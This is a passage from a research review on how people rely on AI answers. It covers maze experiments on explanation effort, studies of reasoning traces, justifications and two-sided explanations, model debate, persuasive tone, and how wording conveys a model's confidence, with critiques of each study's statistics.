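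If an AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking gains the user at most 10 cents per answer on average. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, checking gains at most a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would trace a long path for that. A designer can make checking more worthwhile by raising the value of a correct answer or by making checking easier.

An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking the model's answer much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, adding up the calories in a list of ingredients is hardly easier than guessing a meal's calories from a photograph.

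They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI named an exit. In most of the experiments the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. When it was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall, so people could always find the error by checking the path.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' first experiment compared showing the answer alone with showing the answer and a highlighted path. As they predicted, the path made no difference to overreliance on small mazes (10 squares to a side) and reduced it on large ones (50). They also predicted a reduction on medium mazes (25) but did not find one, so the path apparently has to save a lot of effort to reduce overreliance. Accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so people were probably not just rejecting more answers, whether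 right or wrong.

The second experiment tested format directly. Instead of a highlighted line, 170 new participants saw the path written beside the maze as a list of moves ("left, up, right" and so on). The content was the same, but readers had to map each word onto the drawing. On both medium and large mazes, they overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. The comparison group came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two formats. Still, the likely lesson is that an explanation can contain everything needed to expose an error but fail because using it takes a lot of work.

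In a small third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people don't insist on following an AI they can see is wrong, but the design is hard to copy in a product. Software that can detect where the path should turn blue can also detect that the answer is wrong, so it could withhold the answer instead.

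The fourth experiment varied the reward. People overrelied less when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent, which fits the effect of payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender" experiments. In the fifth experiment, people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. The second amount changed after each choice, so their choices showed how many credits they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

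These results support the idea that people check an AI's answers more when checking takes less effort, at least in a game with no serious consequences. The mazes needed no special knowledge, and careful inspection always revealed the AI's mistakes. A language model, however, may give reasons for a wrong answer that contain no visible flaw. A designer can test whether an explanation makes checking faster by timing people as they find errors with and without it. If the explanation doesn't speed them up, it is unlikely to make them check more.

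### An early warning from before chatbots

Bansal and colleagues ran the experiment whose law-school questions Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT, which left room for each to correct the other's mistakes.

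The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence score, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an explanation to these. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's label. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers, drawing on a test-preparation book. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. On the reviews, they earned another bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by always following the AI.

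Explanations did not reliably raise accuracy in any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's label. Both groups did better than the AI alone (84%) and people alone (82%), so the AI was useful even without explanations.

The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing them led participants to rely on the AI less.

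The researchers coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Only 17 people, about 5% of those who had seen explanations, described using them to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT the share was 2%. People don't always report what they do, but the low figure fits the idea that checking takes too much effort. An LSAT question took about a minute to answer, and checking an argument for one option meant working through much of the same logic.

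### Written explanations for puzzles and for arguments

The explanations in that experiment were highlighted words and short arguments written by a person. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by language models. Two of their three experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose the missing shape in a patterned grid from eight options, and the third used LSAT questions.

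In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though it did not make them more accurate.

The staged design separates the effect of the answer from that of the reasons, which a comparison of final scores can't do. But the explanation always came last, after people had already seen the puzzle twice, so some of the extra confidence may have come from a third look. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest.

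Cohen and colleagues' second experiment assigned 100 people to five groups. One group worked without AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the answer, or a probability for each of the eight options. Recovery, meaning how often people overcame an AI error, was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. With 20 people per group and four wrong answers each, that is about 13 versus 30 recoveries out of 80. The difference is large but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055), and no form of support was significantly better than the answer alone.

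Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would be if software used the probabilities to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. If the AI's first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, the software would take the AI's answer, and otherwise it would keep the person's. This policy had the highest accuracy in the puzzle experiment, but they calculated that from the responses of the 20 people in the probability group, and nobody worked under such a system. The result suggests that instead of explaining every answer, a system could let people decide the cases where the model is unsure.

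The LSAT experiment, with 80 people, came out very differently.

| Support | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|
| Answer with probabilities | 47.0% |
| Answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer with a person's explanation | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

The model was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw only its answer would have done better by accepting every answer. Some of the improvement with explanations could come from people being more willing to accept right answers, but that alone could raise their accuracy to at most 60%. To reach 72.5%, they must also have correctly answered at least 31% of the questions the model got wrong. This is evidence that the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

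Participants rated the model's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, although the differences in trust were not statistically reliable. The probabilities were of little use because the model usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability, whether or not the answer was right. In the puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out and matched the model's accuracy more closely.

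### Why the two tasks may differ

Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how people hold each kind of problem in mind. An LSAT question is already an argument in words, so a written explanation can break it into steps that the reader can inspect directly. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences about shapes and positions back into a picture, which uses up the attention needed to solve it. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, because highlighting the path worked but describing it in words did not.

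This account is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in what the explanations contained. For the puzzles, the model was prompted to explain only its chosen answer. For the LSAT, it was prompted to write one or two sentences on each of the four options and how that option related to the question. A reader could compare the options and might notice a better case for one the model had not chosen. This resembles the maze with paths drawn to all three exits, where Fok and Weld predicted a benefit. The advantage on the LSAT may therefore come from covering the alternatives and have little to do with the task and the explanation both being in language.

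The LSAT result also doesn't show that models explain better than people, because the human and model explanations differed in purpose as well as author. Cohen and colleagues took the human explanations from Bansal's experiment, where the researchers had written each one to argue for its option. The prompt for ChatGPT-5 also allowed it to point out an option's faults.

The second puzzle experiment also varied which AI produced the answers. Some groups saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, and others saw answers from DCNet, a neural network that scores the eight options directly.

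| Group in the second puzzle experiment | Source of the AI's answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Claude for five puzzles, DCNet for five |
| Written explanation | Claude |
| Heatmap | DCNet |
| Probabilities | DCNet |

Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. This made the AI equally accurate in each group, but the puzzles may still have differed in difficulty and the AI's mistakes in plausibility. If Claude's wrong answers were more plausible than DCNet's, people would recover from fewer of them whatever the format. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% may reflect the models, the puzzles or the explanations, and their effects can't be separated with this design.

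The LSAT experiment is cleaner in this respect, because the answers, written explanations and probabilities all came from ChatGPT-5, but it had no group working without AI. In Bansal's pilot, people answered 67% of LSAT questions correctly on their own. The participants and questions may have differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it's possible that people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than they would have unaided.

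The paper also probably contains a copying error. For the LSAT experiment, it reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for differences in recovery and differences in accuracy. The test ranks all 80 participants by their scores, so two different measures would hardly ever produce the same value to two decimal places. The accuracy result doesn't depend on this statistic. If each person answered ten questions, as seems likely from the percentages, the 24-point advantage over the answer alone is more than three times its standard error, even allowing for some correlation between one person's answers. The recovery result is less certain until someone corrects the figure.

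### From "paradox" to task dependence

The paper's first version was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, a name for the idea that fluent explanations make people more confident in an AI without improving their decisions. The staged experiment fits this idea, but the LSAT experiment shows that it doesn't always hold.

Cohen and colleagues have since dropped the title, and the paradox no longer appears in the abstract. The revision is subtitled *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, and they now mainly claim that the best form of support depends on the task and on the evidence available to users. In the abstract, they present the lead of probabilities on the puzzles as descriptive and acknowledge that nothing significantly outperformed the answer alone. They also treat the policy of dividing cases between the AI and people as a benchmark rather than an experimental condition.

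They withdrew the paradox as a headline finding, but the discussion and conclusion still use the phrase, and the conclusion warns that explanations can sometimes undermine performance. For these experiments, that warning rests mainly on the difference in puzzle recovery, which was not statistically significant and came from groups that saw answers from different models.

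## Choosing between reasoning traces, justifications and two-sided arguments

A designer who decides to explain a model's answers must also choose what the explanations contain. A reasoning model has already written a trace, which the designer can show to users. With one more request, a model can also summarise the trace, justify the answer, or argue both for and against it.

### What assistants show

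According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. This description is based on company publications from 2024 and 2025, so it may be out of date. DeepSeek makes the full traces of its R1 model available. OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, write a readable commentary separate from the trace, and Palod and colleagues suspect that the commentary may come after the answer.

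Someone who reads the reasoning display in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is probably reading a rewritten version of the model's reasoning and can't see what it leaves out. Palod and colleagues don't list two-sided explanations among the formats these products show, although a user can always ask for one.

### Four formats on the same exam problems

Palod and colleagues compared these formats in their experiment with hard exam problems. Five groups of 25 people judged whether R1's answers were correct and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Half of the answers were wrong.

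The summaries and justifications were at most 250 words long, and the two-sided explanations were at most 250 words per side. For justifications, the model was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, so it had to defend a wrong answer for half of the problems. For two-sided explanations, it was prompted to explain why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

In the table, recall is the acceptance of right answers, and precision is 100% minus false trust.

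| Format | All answers accepted | Recall | Wrong answers rejected | Precision | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 52.7% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Justification | 66.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 56.1% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.4% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
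| Two-sided | 57.3% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 59.1% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper reports some of these figures twice, with differences of up to about 1.4 points. The percentages suggest that one version leaves out one participant from each group except the two-sided one. The table uses the fuller version. In the other version, accuracy with traces is also 60.4%, and people rejected 45% of wrong answers with traces and 47% with the answer only. Those two groups are in the opposite order in the table, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

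### Whether only two-sided explanations improve judgment

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They describe reasoning traces and justifications as persuasive but not informative. Their own figures don't support this contrast between the formats.

| Format | Right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
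|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6 points | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Justification | 16 points | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 15 points | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 21 points | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided | 21 points | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with traces and with two-sided explanations, but they accepted more answers overall with traces. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. A format that merely persuaded people would have raised both acceptance rates. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the same number of answers as the answer-only group, but more of those answers were right.

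Two other statements in the paper conflict with its tables. The introduction claims that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer-only group had the highest false trust. The paper also claims that only the two-sided format led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but summaries also did both, by a smaller margin.

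The regressions in the appendix account for differences in participants' skill and problems' difficulty. Accuracy was nearly the same for traces and two-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93). Two comparisons of people's judgments were significant. Relative to two-sided explanations, the odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower when people saw only the answer (p = 0.03), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 73% higher when they saw a justification (p = 0.02).

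Both p-values look too low. Ordinary tests on the raw counts give about 0.15 and 0.12, and the paper's own simple interval for the first difference runs from −2.6 to +17 points. Allowing for differences between people and problems would normally widen the intervals, but the regressions' intervals are narrower than the raw counts imply. The paper doesn't test traces against the answer alone, but the counts give p = 0.14, so the evidence for traces is about as strong as the evidence for two-sided explanations. A larger experiment could confirm both benefits or neither. The plain justification has the weakest support, since people accepted more wrong answers with it (58%) than with any other format and were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than with a summary.

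### Readers who could solve the problem

The table divides the accuracy of participants' judgments by how familiar they had said each problem was.

| What the participant said | Answer only | Justification | Summary | Trace | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I know the answer | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| I might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
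| I cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

For people who already knew the answer, no explanation format did better than the answer alone. The low figures for traces and two-sided explanations might mean that long or critical text makes people doubt what they know. But this row contains few judgments (61.5% could be 8 out of 13, or 16 out of 26), so the drop could easily be due to chance.

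Palod and colleagues report that two-sided explanations work best for people who aren't confident of solving the problem. The middle row fits this, but among people who couldn't solve the problem at all, traces were about two points better on both accuracy and false trust. It is safer to conclude only that people who needed help judged better with almost any explanation than with none.

### Explanations that people like

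After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of justifications, 72% of two-sided explanations, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. Only the traces were text that R1 itself produced while working out its answer. A different model wrote the justifications from the question and the answer alone, so they contained no information about how R1 reached that answer.

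People accepted 87% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they called it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that a convincing trace makes people worse at catching errors. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer may call its explanation unhelpful for that reason. A "was this helpful?" button on a trace may therefore mostly measure whether users agreed with the answer. With two-sided explanations, by contrast, people judged more answers correctly when they found the explanation helpful (64% versus 51%).

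In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust a model less when its explanation is deliberately false. They asked 99 people to imagine being a news reporter who uses AI to help choose a headline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote headlines in 11 response styles. In some, the model explained its reasoning before or after the headline, and in two, the researchers told it to give a false explanation.

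When participants rated each response separately, trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and didn't differ reliably between styles (p = 0.60). When they ranked responses side by side, they placed false explanations below ordinary ones but above responses that only claimed the model had thought carefully.

The experiment provides little evidence about catching errors because a headline has no right answer and the researchers couldn't verify that the ordinary explanations were faithful. It does suggest that people notice a poor explanation more easily when they can compare it with another. Most products show one response at a time, but a two-sided explanation includes a comparison within that response, which may partly explain its effect.

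### What readers misunderstand in a trace

People who read a trace may think they are watching the model work out its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They used traces that two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 primary-school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time, left the rest in place, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the next sentence's meaning changed substantially, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

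They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

One problem is to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct choice is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because without it the model started planning what to find instead of restating the distance. An earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints is a more obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the length from the problem itself.

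Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no reliable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for R1's traces and 21% for Qwen-3's. The below-chance result for Qwen-3 suggests that readers were following a plausible but often wrong account of the reasoning.

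This is good evidence that people can't diagnose a model by reading its trace, since they are often mistaken when they conclude that a remark in it led to the answer. It is much weaker evidence against using a trace to check an answer, which doesn't require knowing what caused each step. Levy and colleagues also used only problems that the models solved correctly, so there were no wrong answers to catch. Palod and colleagues' participants may well have misunderstood how R1 worked and still found some of its mistakes.

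### Checking facts with arguments on both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided explanations on factual claims. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half true and half false, from a collection that other people had written to be misleading. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short, one-sided explanation, and a fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments that the claim was true and that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

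ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where that verdict was right and claims where it was wrong, including for groups that never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
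| Search results | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Search results and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's one-sided explanations as with search results (74% and 73% correct), and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate with its explanation than with no help.

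Two-sided explanations raised accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%. Judging by the reasons people gave for their decisions, they chose the side with the stronger argument in about 42% of cases. In 27%, ChatGPT could not make a case for the wrong answer, so both explanations supported the same conclusion, and people accepted it. For example, when arguing for a false claim about the only verified sled from *Citizen Kane*, ChatGPT first called the claim true but then wrote that there had been more than one sled.

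The two-sided group never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so it had no single answer to follow. Some of the improvement may come from hiding the verdict, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of showing arguments for both sides. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment always saw the model's answer, so that experiment is the better guide for a product that has to give one.

Readers were no more accurate with two-sided explanations than with search. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of roughly 69% for two-sided explanations. One reason is that ChatGPT could invent facts to support its arguments. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he was third, and against it by saying he was fifth. Both arguments cited Wikipedia and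 were worded confidently, so a reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which was right. The Wikipedia paragraphs could settle the question, and contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims.

Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. A stronger model may invent fewer facts, but it may also argue competently for the wrong side in cases where GPT-3.5's arguments were noticeably flawed.

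### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers over several rounds, replying to each other, and a judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set up that situation with questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not.

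Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Both set-ups limited the models to 900 words. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

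These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In tests with models as judges, Khan and colleagues also found that choosing more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This is probably because a skilled debater gains more from arguing for the correct answer when an opponent is ready to expose a false argument.

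An earlier experiment on the same kind of task found no such advantage when AI models debated. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with a single AI adviser. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser. The AI debaters used less than half as many quotations from the story as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. This suggests that debate helps only when the debaters are good at producing evidence.

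A later experiment used claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions, instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy with a single adviser fell most among people who started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%. These results support the main finding of Khan and colleagues on a subject closer to everyday use, although debate improved accuracy by less.

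Models are a poor substitute for human judges in tests of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no difference in accuracy between debate and a single adviser when the judges were models. Debate tended to push these judges further towards their initial answers, right or wrong.

Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations came from one model in one pass, with no replies between the sides and no quotations that software could verify. Debate differs on each of these points, and the differences could matter. Letting the judge ask questions seems to matter less, since it made little difference to human accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a 2024 study that tried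 "double consultancy", with an adviser for each side, and found it the strongest of the simpler alternatives to debate. A designer who can't run a full debate might therefore start with verified quotations on both sides and add replies only if tests show a benefit.

### Whether a case against makes sound answers look doubtful

Two-sided explanations include arguments against every answer, even correct ones. Readers may then reject a correct answer because the objections look serious, or because they assume that a question with arguments on both sides must be unsettled.

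Si and colleagues' results support this when the alternative is a one-sided explanation. When ChatGPT's verdict was right, people's accuracy was 87% with a one-sided explanation and 73% with arguments on both sides (p = 0.008). In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 68% of right answers with two-sided explanations, compared with 74% with justifications and 75% with traces, though neither difference was significant. In both experiments, people still did better on these cases with a two-sided explanation than with none, by 12 percentage points in the first and 7 in the second.

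In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was weak. It listed mistakes that someone could make, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting to halve the result, but didn't identify any that R1 had made. This might reassure a careful reader, but a hurried one would see a long paragraph of reasons for doubt. A better prompt might require the model to name the step that fails or say that it found no such step, but these experiments didn't test one.

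Two-sided arguments lead users to accept fewer of the model's correct verdicts, which matters less the more often the model is wrong. In Si and colleagues' experiment, these arguments lowered users' accuracy by 14 points where ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 points where it was wrong. At those rates, they improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, two-sided arguments are worth using only where believing an error does more than six times as much harm as doubting a correct verdict.

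For a model that is again right 90% of the time, the same calculation with Palod and colleagues' figures shows that two-sided explanations are better than traces only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. This threshold is rough because it depends on differences of about 7 points between groups of 25 people. A travel assistant that suggests restaurants is unlikely to reach it. A tool that checks drug interactions probably does, but if errors are harmful enough, it is better to have a pharmacist check every answer.

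## Setting the length, tone and stated confidence

Presenting a case against every answer casts doubt on right and wrong answers alike, but doubt would be more useful if it appeared mainly beside the wrong ones. The probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text it produces often give some indication of which answers are wrong. Readers normally see only the finished text, and its length and tone may give them a very different impression of how likely the answer is to be right.

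### What the model's probabilities show and readers miss

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches readers. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

For multiple-choice questions, the confidence of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 was the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose, after its probabilities for A, B, C and D were scaled to add up to 100%. For trivia questions, a small version of GPT-4o wrote a short answer, then judged whether that answer was true or false in response to a second prompt. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to "true".

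In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the models' own probabilities, and most knew too little about the topics to judge the answers without the explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues compare the two sets of estimates in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. Steyvers describes it in UC Irvine's announcement (2025) as a disconnect between what models know and what people think they know. The discrimination gap is the difference in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

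| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 10 points | 26 points | 15 points |
| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 15 points | 29 points | 23 points |
| PaLM 2: AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o: calibration error | 14 points | 17 points | 11 points |
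| GPT-4o: AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better. The models' AUC was 0.75. If impressions follow bell curves, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for readers and about 0.95 for the models.

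The discrimination gap is large for all three models, but the calibration gap is not always large, and on the trivia questions it was only about 2 points. The choice of questions may also have made readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread across the range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions people saw, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident.

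There are two possible reasons why explanations sound surer than the model's probabilities warrant. First, developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments don't test either idea.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 179 new participants saw explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. The prompts made the model write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Each level of confidence came in three lengths: a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) and a bare statement of about 9 words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The model had already chosen its answer, so a longer explanation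 could not make the answer more accurate.

Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the bare statement. The data are 25 times as likely if the difference between long and short explanations is real as if it isn't (a Bayes factor of 25). But the extra text did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the data are about four times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one (a Bayes factor of 0.23).

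These results don't show whether people respond to length itself or to the number of reasons, because the long explanations usually gave more reasons than the short ones, and the bare statements gave none. An experiment could separate the two by padding a short explanation with empty sentences. The results also don't show that the shortest explanation is always best. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that helped people with law-school questions had a sentence or two on every option. Extra length is useful when it lets the reader compare or check something, but the long explanations in these results mostly added support for an answer the model had already picked.

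### A persuasive tone

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the tone of the explanations while keeping their average length and reading level fairly similar. They had GPT-4o use details about a person to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Its predictions were correct about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

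One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a prose explanation, which the model was prompted to write in a neutral form, in "a persuasive style" or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One case was a manager with a degree and large capital gains who worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation was that, although this was less than full-time, bonuses and stock options could make up for it. The propaganda-style explanation described the short week as a strategic choice and the manager as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph". Both explanations used her short hours, which counted against the prediction, to support it.

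The 320 participants each made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. Marusich and colleagues had preregistered three predictions.

| Measure | What they predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Similar with the prediction alone and a neutral explanation, lower with mild persuasion, lowest with extreme | No reliable difference (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance | Higher with more persuasion | Highest with neutral explanations, which raised it above the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and lower again with extreme ones |
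| Calibration | Best with the prediction alone and neutral explanations | No evidence that the explanations mattered |

The most ordinary explanation therefore produced the clearest rise in reliance. People may have found the propaganda absurd, so the extreme condition may be a poor guide to the effect of a slightly salesy product. The mildly persuasive condition is closer to such a product, but its rise in reliance was not quite statistically significant.

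If the model is usually right, following it more often should improve accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This helps explain the flat accuracy, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises people's acceptance of both its right and its wrong predictions by 5 percentage points. Accuracy then rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, too small a gain to detect reliably with 80 people per condition.

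The same analysis gives some reason to avoid persuasive explanations. People took longest to decide after seeing extreme explanations. About 23% of those who saw either persuasive style were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, although this difference could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write explanations from the same prompts. The tone changed in a broadly similar way, but they did not test these newer explanations on people.

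### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was "not sure" and highest when it wrote that it was "sure". The experimenters assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence, so an explanation might express doubt even when that confidence was very high.

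To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers reanalyzed only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" 65% to 75%, and "sure" anything higher. Both gaps were smaller in these responses for all three models, as the last column of the first table shows. On trivia, readers' calibration error was lower than the model's own, probably because the model was underconfident on those questions.

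No participant used a system that matched its wording in this way, so the result is a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 20 points. Both were still better than with ordinary explanations, but by a smaller margin.

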